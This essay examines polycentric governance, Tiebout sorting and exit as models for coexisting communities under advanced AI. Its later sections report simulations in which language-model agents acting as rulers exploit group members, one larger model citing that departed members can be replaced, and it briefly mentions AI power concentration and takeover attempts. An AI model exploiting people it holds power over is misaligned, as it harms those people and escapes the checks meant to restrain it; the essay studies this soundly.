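# Polycentric governance and competitive federalism as models for a pluralist order under advanced AI

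## The question and the ideas it rests on

Polycentric governance has several centres of decision that are formally independent but take account of one another. Competitive federalism is a narrower idea, in which the states or provinces of a federation make many of their own laws and compete for residents and investment inside a common market. Political scientists and economists developed both ideas for towns, fisheries and nations, long before capable AI systems existed. Since about 2025, some AI researchers have borrowed them as models of how people with very different values could go on living beside one another under advanced AI.

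They hope for a world of many communities, where a community means any group with its own rules and rule-makers, such as a town, a state, an online group or a settlement. One community might ban AI tutors while its neighbour lets AI judges run its courts. But communities come into conflict. They quarrel over land and water, one arms itself, or another refuses to let its members leave. In most countries, a national government can handle these conflicts because it is a central enforcer, a body that can compel every community to follow common rules. Could many communities with different values coexist under advanced AI without a central enforcer, or does every plan for such a world assume one, perhaps without naming it?

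### Many centres: the Los Angeles example

The definition of polycentric governance goes back to an article about American cities by Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961). Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren were political scientists, and Charles Tiebout was an economist. They were arguing with reformers who saw the American metropolis as pathological. A region such as Los Angeles had no government of its own, only counties, cities, special districts, and state and federal agencies with overlapping territories. The reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the pieces into one large authority, which the article nicknames Gargantua.

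Ostrom (1991) reprinted the article thirty years later in *The Meaning of American Federalism*. It defines a polycentric political system as one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. Whether those centres also work as a system has to be established case by case. They do so to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts and joint undertakings, or turn to some mechanism for resolving conflicts, so that their behaviour towards one another becomes consistent and predictable.

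Lakewood, a suburb that became a city in 1954, shows the competitive side. It bought its public services from Los Angeles County instead of producing them. The county sold policing at a set price for each patrol car on continuous duty, including supporting services. A city on this plan could also produce a service itself, or hire a private contractor or a neighbouring city, and the county became more responsive as rival sellers appeared. Ostrom and his co-authors conceded that harbours, airports, mass transit and imported water may suit a single large authority, and they thought that nobody could judge in advance between this system and a single metropolitan government.

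Water was harder to arrange. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct alone and shared the new supply with adjoining areas only if they gave up their separate existence and joined the city. This caused enough opposition that later projects had to proceed by consent. The cities negotiated the next big project, an aqueduct from the Colorado River, through a league of cities, and then set up a new water district to build it. Elinor Ostrom worked with Vincent Ostrom and Tiebout in those years. *Beyond Markets and States*, her account of her later research on shared resources, describes her early study of this water industry as formative.

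The agencies did not settle everything by consent. When several suppliers pumped from the same underground basins, their conflicting claims went to the state courts, which became the main authority for disputes between water agencies. Local officials liked courts because a judge decides only the case at hand. They were much warier of the state legislature, and bargained hard with one another partly to keep it out. So the most impressive cooperation in the article happened under a government that could have imposed a settlement. Los Angeles is only one case, and there is no comparison region without a state government, so we can't tell how much the cities would have agreed on without one.

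Versions of the definition differ on this point. In the 1991 reprint, the centres may turn to "mediating mechanisms" to resolve their conflicts. Tufts University's web page *Polycentrism* has "central mechanisms" instead. A central mechanism may bind parties who are unwilling to talk, whereas a mediator helps those who are willing. Both versions present this as one of several options, but the Tufts wording includes a central body in the definition.

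By 1991 Vincent Ostrom had rejected the theory that a society needs a single centre of supreme authority, but he still wanted enforcement. He took from Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote *The Federalist*, the view that a government must be able to enforce its laws on individuals, and he wanted every unit in a federal system to have its own executive and courts for this purpose. He therefore proposed many enforcers with overlapping territories and no supreme one, which is a real alternative both to a single enforcer and to none.

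Under polycentric governance, many independent bodies have authority to make rules for others, whereas under anarchy nobody does. In Los Angeles, a great many bodies could tax and punish. A government that decentralises delegates some of its power and can presumably take it back, but the centres in a polycentric system hold power in their own right. In a hierarchy, every unit has a superior who can settle any question for it, while a city in a polycentric system may have to obey a court about groundwater and nobody about its parks. The Californian cities fit this description imperfectly. They owed their legal existence to state law, and their independence was safe largely because the state's courts respected it.

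### One centre: the singleton

At the opposite extreme is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could stop it. France is a central enforcer for its towns, but it is not a singleton, because other states exist alongside it.

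Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that communities with very different customs could flourish under it and hardly notice it in daily life. We therefore learn little by counting the communities in a plan, since even ten thousand of them may share one enforcer.

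One of Bostrom's examples has no ruler and comes close to having no enforcer at all. It is a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can detect and penalise breaches, the remaining agents gain by adopting it too. The code is then self-enforcing, meaning that every party finds it worthwhile to keep, given how the others will respond. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

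The opposite of a singleton is a world of several powers with none above them, which writers on AI usually call multipolar. The term is broader than "polycentric", since powers at war with one another make a multipolar world but hardly a system in the sense of the 1961 definition. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds research on such scenarios, describes a spectrum that runs from a global authority keeping order through a single superintelligent system and strict surveillance to AI agents and humans cooperating through shared protocols, institutions and norms. A handful of governments, each with its own national AI project, would fall somewhere between.

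### The six jobs of an enforcer

A central enforcer does more than punish. It has six jobs, and there is an example of each in southern California around 1960.

- Fixing boundaries and membership: when the incorporation of a new city or the annexation of a neighbouring area led to conflict, California's courts resolved it.
- Judging disputes: the same courts ruled on who could pump how much from a shared groundwater basin.
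- Punishing breaches: a town that cares less than its neighbours about a common service may refuse to pay its share, and then somebody needs the power to impose sanctions.
- Defending communities from attack: no suburb kept an army, because the federal government defended them all.
- Guaranteeing the right to leave: a family that disliked its suburb's taxes could move to the next one, and the first suburb had no power to hold it.
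- Stopping harms that cross borders: Pasadena suffered severe smog from an air basin far larger than the city, so control passed to county districts and then increasingly to the state.

A community can do one of these jobs well and be unable to do another. It may have excellent courts for its own members but no defence against a better-armed neighbour. Anyone who proposes an order without an enforcer therefore needs to explain how each of the six jobs would be done.

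Ostrom and his co-authors already had a view on which problems communities can solve by themselves. Towns easily agreed to lend each other fire engines, since a great fire might strike any of them and the costs and benefits fell about evenly. Pollution was harder. A town that cleaned up its factories alone would bear the full cost but share the benefit with everyone, and its firms would compete against firms next door that paid nothing. So each town excused its inaction by pointing to the others. Where costs and benefits fell unevenly, they called for governmental mechanisms, with sanctions if necessary. On their account, voluntary agreement is therefore weakest in the last of the six jobs, and advanced AI may well add to the harms that cross borders.

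### Who has carried these models into the debate on AI

For a long time the debate on advanced AI centred on the singleton, one system that improves itself, outstrips every rival and shapes the future. Its makers would have to get its values right the first time. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, by the blogger elsiejang1, traces how that debate changed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, proposed that superintelligent capability would come instead from many specialised AI services. In December 2025 a group at Google DeepMind described general intelligence arising from an economy of interacting agents. If AI develops this way, the work shifts from perfecting one system towards designing institutions for many.

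Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, offers the most hopeful version in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He envisions AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by private bargaining when bargaining takes little money or effort.

The fullest philosophical case comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics, citing the deep disagreements that persist even among educated and well-informed people. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of society as a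 many-coloured quilt. They argue that AI systems should have rich information about the setting in which they act, let communities shape the norms they follow, keep adapting, and answer to several overlapping authorities, from individual users and app developers to regulators.

Leibo and colleagues argue that conventions, negotiation, courts and legislatures hold a society of diverse communities together, and they acknowledge that some of this involves coercion. Their example is the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They also expect the company that provides a base model to maintain basic safety guardrails underneath whatever communities add, so their account has at least two enforcers, a state and a model provider. On cooperation between countries, they suggest only that the world may need new systems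 to reward contributors and sanction free riders.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, builds on this work. They want alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They contrast two regimes. In the centralised one, the institution that trains a model gives it a single framework of values before anyone else can adapt it, which creates a "values chokepoint" and much the same output for everybody. In the polycentric one, many influences shape a variety of base models, which intermediary institutions then adapt for particular communities. Groups can write their own norms together, and any group can "fork and exit" by copying the common version, changing it and using the result instead.

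Laukkonen and colleagues distrust a centre because they think knowledge of the good life is local and scattered, so any central definition of it collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism. Yet they concede that safety alignment, the part that prevents harm, can arguably survive some central direction. This concession is important because it leaves room for a common minimum standard of safety, which somebody has to maintain. Governments also license private regulators in their scheme. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is more explicit about the need for government. It proposes a federal, polycentric order in which AI systems count as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and it acknowledges that the whole design presupposes a government structure capable of distributing power.

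A single authority might also misuse its power, which is a more practical reason to distrust it. Leibo and colleagues expect some AI systems and some people to seek power whatever anyone does, and they think the main danger is that one entity, or a tight coalition, will gather an overwhelming amount of it. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton is more likely than not, points out that if one state among many goes bad, its people may emigrate, other states may overtake it or intervene, and better examples abroad may inspire reform. A bad singleton would remove all these protections. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a contest for ultimate power favours ruthless people, and that rival states might attack first if they expected one project to win. It also concedes that many powerful actors could mean many owners of engineered pathogens and cyberweapons, with constant attempts at takeover.

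Lasting disagreement about values is a good argument against a central authority that defines the good life, but not against one that only repels invaders and protects people's freedom to leave. The worry about concentrated power applies to this more limited authority as well, because a body strong enough to stop any attack could also launch one. elsiejang1 notes that the same problem arises even in a world of many AI agents, because they will need some infrastructure for identity, contracts and disputes, and whoever builds it will hold real power over everyone who uses it.

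## Sorting people by letting them move

Polycentric governance leaves neighbours who disagree to bargain or go to court. Charles Tiebout, who co-wrote the Los Angeles article, had earlier suggested the simpler option of letting them live in different towns. Each community offers its own mix of taxes and services, people move to the one whose mix they like best, and nobody has to decide whose taste is right. Economists call this Tiebout sorting. The model appeals to anyone who hopes that communities with different values can coexist without a central enforcer, because it seems to need only the freedom to move.

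### The problem Tiebout set out to solve

A public good, in the economist Paul Samuelson's sense, is something one person can enjoy without leaving less of it for anyone else, such as national defence. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956) takes up a problem that Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had found in paying for such goods. A government would like to tax each person according to what the good is worth to her, but only she knows that figure, and she has a reason to understate it, because doing so lowers her tax while she still enjoys whatever the others pay for. This free-rider problem led Musgrave and Samuelson to conclude that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods. The decision therefore falls to politics, which Tiebout thought handled it unsatisfactorily.

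Tiebout accepted their conclusion for national spending, so his solution leaves defence to a national government. But he noted that local governments also spend a great deal. In 1954 they spent about $17 billion on goods and services, compared with about $15 billion by the federal government outside defence. People can also move between towns more easily than between nations. When a family chooses a suburb for its schools, police, parks and taxes, it reveals preferences it would have hidden from a tax collector, much as shoppers reveal theirs by what they buy.

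To show when this would work, he set out what he called an extreme model, with seven assumptions:

1. People are fully mobile and move to the community that best suits their fixed preferences.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending, and they react to the differences.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where anyone lives. Tiebout suggests imagining that everybody lives on dividends.
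5. No community's services help or harm people in another community.
6. Each bundle of services has an optimal population, the one at which it costs least per head, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
7. Communities below their optimal size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and those at it try to stay there.

He illustrated the limit on size with a beach. Suppose a town's optimal population is 13,000, and at that size its families want 500 yards of beach between them. Its beach is 600 yards long. The town cannot double in size, because twice as many people would want 1,000 yards, so anyone else who wants to live in such a town must find a similar one or accept their second choice. Then suppose that lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages. Taxes rise in every beach town, and residents who hardly care about swimming must decide whether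 a lower tax bill is worth the cost of moving inland. If enough of them move, the country employs fewer lifeguards, just as it would buy less of any product whose price had risen, and no council has to ask residents how much they value the beach.

Tiebout also considered a more extreme version of his model, with an infinite number of communities, each with a different budget. Everyone then finds a perfect match, but there may be as many communities as people, and he dismissed this as the trite solution of "making each person his own municipal government". The same problem could arise if technology made communities easy to found, since people who each had a perfect match might share nothing with one another.

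### Two towns and one service

Suppose 200 people live in two towns of 100, and a swimming pool costs 10 per person. In each town, 50 people value the pool at 30 and 50 value it at 4. Both towns provide the pool and charge everyone 10. Those who value it at 30 gain 20 each and the others lose 6 each, so the net gain across the two towns is 1,400.

Now the second town drops the pool and the tax, and moving is free. Its 50 keen residents move to the first town, where they still gain 20 each. The first town's 50 indifferent residents move to the second and stop losing 6 each. The total gain rises to 2,000. We have learned, without a vote or a questionnaire, who values the pool at more than 10. We don't know how much more, so sorting reveals less than honest answers to a questionnaire would.

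If moving costs 8 over the same period as the pool, the keen residents of the second town still move, because they would lose 20 by staying. The indifferent residents of the first town would gain only 6 by leaving, so they stay and keep paying for a pool they don't want. Sorting stops halfway, with 150 people in the first town and 50 in the second.

| | 100 keen people | 100 indifferent people | Moving costs | Total |
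|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed towns, both with a pool | 2,000 | −600 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Fully sorted, moving is free | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Sorted halfway, moving costs 8 | 2,000 | −300 | −400 | 1,300 |

In this example, partial sorting leaves the two towns worse off overall than no sorting, even though every mover chose sensibly. When the second town closed its pool, it saved its indifferent residents 300 but cost its keen ones 400 in moving expenses. But if the values are yearly and people pay for a move only once, an indifferent resident recovers the expense in under two years, and sorting continues until it is complete. The result therefore depends on how long people expect to stay and how long they expect the town's policy to last. People can also lose much more than their moving expenses when they leave. Someone leaving a close religious community may lose her family and her standing.

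Tiebout acknowledged that higher moving costs make the allocation worse, though he added that shoppers also pay to travel. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's*, James Buchanan, the economist who developed the theory of clubs, saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency and not as a way of forming like-minded groups, though economists often present the two men as allies.

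### Where the theory breaks down

Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, put the model into rigorous form. He proved that under very special assumptions a stable arrangement exists and is Pareto optimal, which means that no change could help one person without hurting another. But those assumptions make local public goods essentially private. The pool above has the same flaw, since at a constant 10 a head it is effectively a private good. Bewley then relaxed the assumptions in several ways and gave counterexamples in which either no stable arrangement exists or people settle into a wasteful one.

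Here is an example of waste, with illustrative numbers that are not Bewley's. Suppose a clinic costs 600 however many people use it, and there are two towns of 50 people, where each person values the clinic at 10. Neither town builds it, because the total benefit would be only 500. If all 100 people lived in one town, the benefit would be 1,000, for a net gain of 400. But nobody gains by moving first, because a town of 51 still can't justify the clinic, so everyone stays put unless somebody organises a joint move.

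Sorting can be unstable. Suppose that towns tax income at 10% and spend the money equally on all residents. A hundred rich people earn 100 each and a hundred poor people earn 20 each. Living apart, the rich get services worth 10 each and the poor get 2. So the poor move to the rich town, and everyone gets 6. The rich now pay 10 in tax for services worth 6, so they start a new town, and the poor follow them. Nechyba (2007) calls this the musical chairs problem in a survey of the field, *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*.

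Zoning can stop poorer households from following richer ones into their towns, for example by banning small houses. Economists disagree about how much inefficiency remains. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, found that when towns rely on property taxes, a single central provider is often more efficient than many local ones, because poorer households crowd into richer communities. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, replies that zoning is the key mechanism that prevents this crowding, and that with zoning in place, a market-like process does supply local public goods. If he is right, the market works because towns can keep people out.

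Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz showed in 1981 that town officials can pocket tax money even when residents are free to leave, because people can move but land can't. Suppose there are many identical towns where a plot rents for 20 a year, and the officials of one town add a tax of 5 per plot and spend it on themselves. If rents stayed at 20, every tenant would leave. An empty plot earns nothing, so the owners cut the rent to 15. Tenants again pay 20 in all and have no reason to leave, while the officials keep the 5 at the landowners' expense. Adding more towns doesn't remove the problem, because tenants already had plenty of alternatives and the land still can't move. Competition does limit how much officials can take, as Nechyba notes, but it can't stop them entirely unless the supply of land is perfectly elastic.

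Homeowners are in a worse position than tenants. A homeowner who wants to leave a badly run town has to sell a house whose price has already fallen. She bears the loss whether she stays or goes, so her threat of leaving is a weaker check on rulers.

Bet On It's *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model* mocks the opposite belief, that competition between towns removes all waste. If it did, everything local governments do would be efficient, including zoning and huge parks that almost nobody uses.

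The theory works better for clubs, groups that share a service without sharing territory. Nechyba summarises the results as showing that members' choices among clubs lead to efficient provision if the clubs are small, compete with one another and don't affect outsiders. An online community is close to a club in this sense, but a settlement with farms, a water supply and a power station is not. The more a community's wealth lies in things that can't move, the more its rulers can take.

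### Evidence from house prices and moves

Wallace Oates (1969) ran the first well-known test. He reasoned that if families compare towns, they will bid more for houses in towns with good services and less where taxes are high. He found that pattern in New Jersey suburbs. Economists call it capitalisation, because house prices come to include the value of a town's policies. According to Nechyba, many later studies have confirmed it.

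Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar objected in 1974 that the finding also counts against Tiebout. If people pay extra to live in a well-run town, somebody could profit by founding a similar one, which would draw off demand until the premium disappeared. A lasting premium therefore suggests that good communities are scarce. House prices seem to show both that people consider local policy when they choose a home and that the supply of communities does not respond as the full theory requires.

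*Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh, 2008) tests sorting more directly, by measuring how population changed in small California neighbourhoods as toxic air emissions rose or fell during the 1990s. Population density rose where the air improved, relative to where it got worse. Because the study followed the same places over time, permanent attractions such as a sea view can't explain the result. But these emissions depend largely on factories rather than town councils, so the study is good evidence that people move for better local conditions and much weaker evidence that governments compete to provide them.

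People also move to be near particular neighbours. Nechyba reports work by Patrick Bayer, Fernando Ferreira and Robert McMillan (2005) which found that when a public school improves, house prices rise modestly at first. Then richer families arrive and attract more richer families, and the final effect is two to three times the initial one. A town's appeal therefore depends partly on who already lives there, which is hard for its council to change or for a rival town to copy.

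People can also get some of the benefit of sorting without moving. In Nechyba's model, where access to a good school depends on address, the average rich community has four to five times the mean income of the average poor one. When he added private schools, which accept children from anywhere, economic segregation between communities fell by half, because families could live in a cheap district and choose the school separately. Communities that want to live by different values might do better to separate their schools and courts than their housing, if they can agree on the rules for everything they still share.

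### Simulated movers

*Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1997) uses a simulation to study how a town's way of voting affects sorting. Tiebout had treated each town's budget as fixed, but in the simulation each town chose its policies by some voting rule. Citizens with different views on local issues then moved to whichever town they preferred, and the towns voted again. Rules that became more unstable as a town's citizens became more diverse did relatively badly when there was only one town, but relatively well when there were several. Kollman, Miller and Page explain this by analogy with simulated annealing, a search method that uses random jolts to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Unstable politics pushes people out of towns that suit them only passably and gives them the chance to regroup. The simulated citizens follow simple rules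 and lose nothing by moving, but if the result holds outside the simulation, the best constitution for a single country may be a poor one for a town among many.

Recent studies replace the simple rules with language-model agents. A program describes a situation to a language model and carries out the action in the model's reply. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks that held up to 50 each. An agent's score depends on how full its block is, peaking at 1 when the block is half full and falling to 0.9 at 60% full and 0.8 at 40% full. The best outcome is 25 agents in every block. But an agent in a block that is less than half full can often gain by moving to one that is slightly more than half full, and such moves prevent the even spread. All the agents were told to consider both their own score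 and the total, but not how to weigh the two.

Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the best possible total, roughly what you would get if two of the nine blocks were empty and everyone spread evenly over the other seven. An agent that moved alone into an empty block would score 0.04, so no agent has a reason to go first, and the society is stuck for the same reason as the two towns without a clinic. A shared message board raised o1-mini's total to 93% but barely helped o3-mini. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on two DeepSeek models reached 100% without a message board, and many of their moves raised the total but didn't benefit the mover or left the mover worse off.

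Li and colleagues infer that some models are inherently altruistic, and the split persisted when they varied how much the prompt said about other agents. I am more cautious, because the instructions asked agents to consider the total, and some models may just follow that part more closely. The experiment also tests crowding more than sorting, since every agent wants the same thing, the blocks have no taxes or councils, and moving is free. There were no human participants for comparison.

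*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, with and without moving costs. In Schelling's model, residents of two kinds move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences lead to sharp separation. In a run with 400 agents, those given the same bare numbers as Schelling's rule produced the same result, and every agent was satisfied by step 12. When the prompt described the neighbourhood in words and gave agents moving costs and patience to consider, they reached the same segregated pattern at step 18.

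A moving cost stopped sorting halfway in the pool example but only slowed it here, probably because the cost here was one consideration in an agent's description and not a sum that the agent actually lost. The language models' training data also very probably included many accounts of Schelling's model, so the models may be reproducing its well-known outcome.

These simulations show that the mechanism can run on agents that reason in words and that the choice of model can greatly change the outcome, though they can't predict what families would do. The choice of model would matter if people came to rely on AI agents to decide where to live. If most households used the same model, they might all make the same mistake at once.

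### The institutions hidden in the assumptions

Four of the conditions that Tiebout sorting depends on are things that somebody has to provide.

The most obvious requirement is open borders. Tiebout's model requires that people can enter any town that suits them, but also that full towns keep their numbers steady, which he suggests they could do through zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors". If a town can't refuse anyone, it may face the crowding that Calabrese and his co-authors describe. But a town free to refuse anyone can turn people away for their race or religion as easily as for a shortage of beach space. An authority over all the towns therefore has to distinguish limits on numbers from limits on kinds of people, and stop towns from holding on to residents who want to leave.

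Tiebout's model also assumes secure property, though less obviously. Its movers live on dividends, which they keep receiving wherever they live. This requires every community to respect shares that people acquired elsewhere, and no community to confiscate a leaver's savings or tax her departure so heavily that she stays. Within one country, national courts can enforce these conditions. Among communities with separate legal systems, a community that wanted to keep its members could make leaving financially ruinous without physically preventing it.

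Tiebout explicitly assumed that no harms cross borders. Where such harms are serious, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", and he gave the sheriff, the state police and the FBI as examples from law enforcement.

The last condition is a supply of new communities. *Local Public Goods*, a chapter on the economics of cities, derives an efficient outcome only when there are very many cities and developers are free to build new ones. Real supply falls well short. Bayer, Hanming Fang and McMillan (2005, also reported by Nechyba) found relatively few American neighbourhoods that are both mostly black and well provided with good schools and other amenities. Many black families who want those amenities would choose such a neighbourhood and are free to move, but they must usually live among mostly white neighbours instead. The research suggests that racial sorting accounts for half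 of the observed differences in access to services such as schooling and protection from crime.

To found a new community, people need land, a legal status that others recognise, and enough settlers arriving together to make it work. Lakewood could become a city because California law provided a procedure for it. Almost all habitable land now belongs to a country, so a new community can usually begin only if that country allows it.

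## Whether the threat of leaving restrains rulers, and who protects it

Tiebout sorting matches people with communities. The freedom to move might also help the people who stay, because a ruler who fears losing residents has a reason to treat them decently. If that threat were strong enough, communities would need no higher authority to keep their rulers honest. The threat's strength depends on how much the ruler loses when people leave, and on whether they can leave.

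### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a party or a state gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

Some possibility of exit makes voice stronger, because a member who can't leave has little to back up a complaint. But if leaving is very easy, people don't bother to complain. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even though shippers could switch to lorries. The railways could draw on public money, so losing customers hardly hurt the managers, and the shippers who left first were those who would have complained loudest. Hirschman also noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents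 to go into exile, because critics caused less trouble from abroad.

So exit restrains rulers only if they lose something when people leave. The railway managers lost almost nothing, and rulers who no longer needed their residents' labour might be just as indifferent.

### What one member is worth to a ruler

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this cost formally. People can live independently or join a group under a ruler, whom the paper calls a centre. Each group pays a fixed fee every round and splits it equally, so members of larger groups pay less. Ordinary members also bear a cost for handing over control. The ruler may exploit any member, taking a fixed amount from that member each round. People can change groups only between epochs, each of which lasts several rounds.

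In the simulated version, the fee is 1, the cost of handing over control is 0.6, and exploitation transfers 0.4 per round. An epoch lasts five rounds, and the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

Joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than living alone, which costs 1. An ordinary member of a group of m people pays 1/m + 0.6, which is 1.1 in a group of two and 0.93 in a group of three. The smallest group worth joining therefore has three people, including the ruler.

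The upper limit comes from the retention value, which is what a ruler loses when one member leaves. Here, when a group of m people loses one member, the ruler's own share of the fee rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), so the retention value is 1/(m(m − 1)). It shrinks quickly as the group grows, because one departure adds little to each person's share when many people split the fee.

An epoch lasts 4.9 rounds on average, allowing for the small chance that the game stops early. If the ruler exploits one member from the start of an epoch, the ruler therefore gains 0.4 × 4.9 = 1.96. The member then leaves for good, and the ruler pays a larger share of the fee for the rest of the game, which lasts another 95 rounds on average. The ruler won't exploit the member if that loss is at least as large as the gain.

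| Group size | Retention value per round | Expected loss if one member leaves | Gain from exploiting that member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 15.85 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.96 |

The loss outweighs the gain in a group of seven but not in a group of eight. The general condition is αδ^L D(m) ≥ d(1 − δ^L), where m is the group size, α the chance that an exploited member leaves, δ the chance that the game continues after a round, L the number of rounds in an epoch, D(m) the retention value and d the amount taken per round. With these numbers and α = 1, the condition reduces to m(m − 1) ≤ 48.5. The left side is 42 for a group of seven and 56 for a group of eight.

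Groups of three to seven can therefore both attract members and restrain their rulers. Thirty people would form between five and ten such groups, since four groups of seven hold only 28 people and ten groups of three hold all thirty. A ruler over all thirty would have almost no reason to avoid exploiting them. Exploiting several members at once doesn't get around the limit, because each departure makes the next a greater loss to the ruler.

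This argument for having many centres applies even to people with identical values and tastes, who would do better under several small rulers than under one large one if exit were their only protection. The proof shows that suitable groups are possible, but not that anyone would form them, and it assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add that members leaving together, a ruler's reputation, audits or legal sanctions could restrain the rulers of larger groups.

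### Simulated rulers and their members

The researchers ran ten simulations to see what groups would form, each with 30 language-model agents using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Each run lasted 20 epochs. In five runs, a randomly chosen agent began as the ruler of all the others. In the other five, everyone began free, one volunteer became a ruler, and the rest chose whether to join. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", so the agents' choices are better evidence of how they calculated than of whether they would knowingly do wrong.

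Several centres emerged in every run. The researchers count an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups have between three and seven members, and 117 of the 200 epochs qualified. But the groups didn't last. They grew beyond seven members, in some cases to 14, and their rulers exploited members. Members then left, and new groups formed around old or new rulers. Agents spent only 25% to 29% of their time in groups of three to seven. Because the definition considers only group size, an epoch could count as polycentric even if exploitation was widespread.

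The payoffs help explain why agents kept joining groups that were too large to restrain a ruler. In a group of 14, a member whom the ruler leaves alone loses 0.67 a round, and one whom the ruler exploits loses 1.07. Joining is better than living alone as long as the chance of exploitation in any round is below about 82%. In a group of three, the chance has to be below 17%. A large group can therefore keep attracting agents even if its ruler exploits members too often for a small group to attract anyone.

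After the first epoch, members were exploited 52.9% of the time in the runs that began under a single ruler, compared with 42.2% in the runs that began with everyone free. Rulers took 91.9% of the total gain from cooperation over living alone in the runs that began free, and 104.4% in the others. The share could exceed 100% because ordinary members, taken together, ended up worse off than if they had never joined. The comparison suggests that concentrated power can have effects that last after the group that held it has broken up, but there were only five runs of each kind, and some of the gap in gains may come from the first epoch, when a single ruler had 29 people to exploit.

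The researchers then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the situations that Luna's agents had faced and compared the two models' decisions. Both models nearly always volunteered to rule, but across 1,988 matched situations, Sol started exploiting new members in 41.8% and Luna in 31.8%. Even in groups of three to seven, where exploitation is unprofitable according to the theory, Sol did so 31% of the time and Luna 21%.

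The models' written explanations differed too. In the 440 situations where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna wrote mainly about the higher fees it would pay after members left, while Sol mostly wrote that others would soon replace them. These may not be the real reasons for the models' choices, but Sol's argument fits the simulation better than the theory does. A member who left could not rejoin the same ruler at once, but regained that option with a probability of one half before each later choice of group. Agents also knew the size of each group but not how its ruler had treated others, so a ruler with a bad record could recruit people who did not know about that record.

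The threat of exit is much weaker when newcomers replace the people who leave. With the numbers above, a ruler of three people who exploits one of them loses money only if that person's place stays empty for more than about 13 rounds, or nearly three epochs. For a ruler of seven, it would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds, twice the length of a run. If newcomers arrive faster than that, a ruler who exploits everyone it can and then recruits replacements will do better than an honest one. The same might be true in a real community with steady immigration.

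Sol's decisions never took effect, so the comparison doesn't show what a society ruled by Sol would look like. People in such a society might have learned to avoid rulers altogether. The study also compares only two models from one company. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more capable rulers would be more restrained by the prospect of people leaving, since a capable ruler may notice sooner that it can replace them.

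The simulation also left out voice, so members couldn't warn one another, complain or agree to leave together. If they had been able to, a ruler who exploited one person might have lost six members, and newcomers might have stayed away.

### Who guarantees the right to leave

The experimenters' program detected every case of exploitation in the simulation and forced the victim to leave at the end of the epoch. Rulers couldn't block departures, seize savings, punish relatives or turn applicants away. Anyone could live alone, safe from attack, knowing what they would lose by it. The program thus guaranteed the right to leave perfectly, and it also kept the membership lists and prevented war.

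In the model, which gives rough estimates, the largest group that exit can restrain falls from seven to five if an exploited member leaves with a probability of one half. It falls to four if the probability is one quarter, and if the probability is zero, exit restrains nobody. Lengthening epochs from five rounds to 20 would lower the limit from seven to three, and letting people leave after every round would raise it to 16. Anything that delays departure or makes it less likely, such as a long contract, a distant border or a confiscated passport, therefore gives the ruler more freedom to exploit.

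Outside a simulation, somebody has to protect people's ability to leave, and three well-known designs for a world of many communities differ on who that would be.

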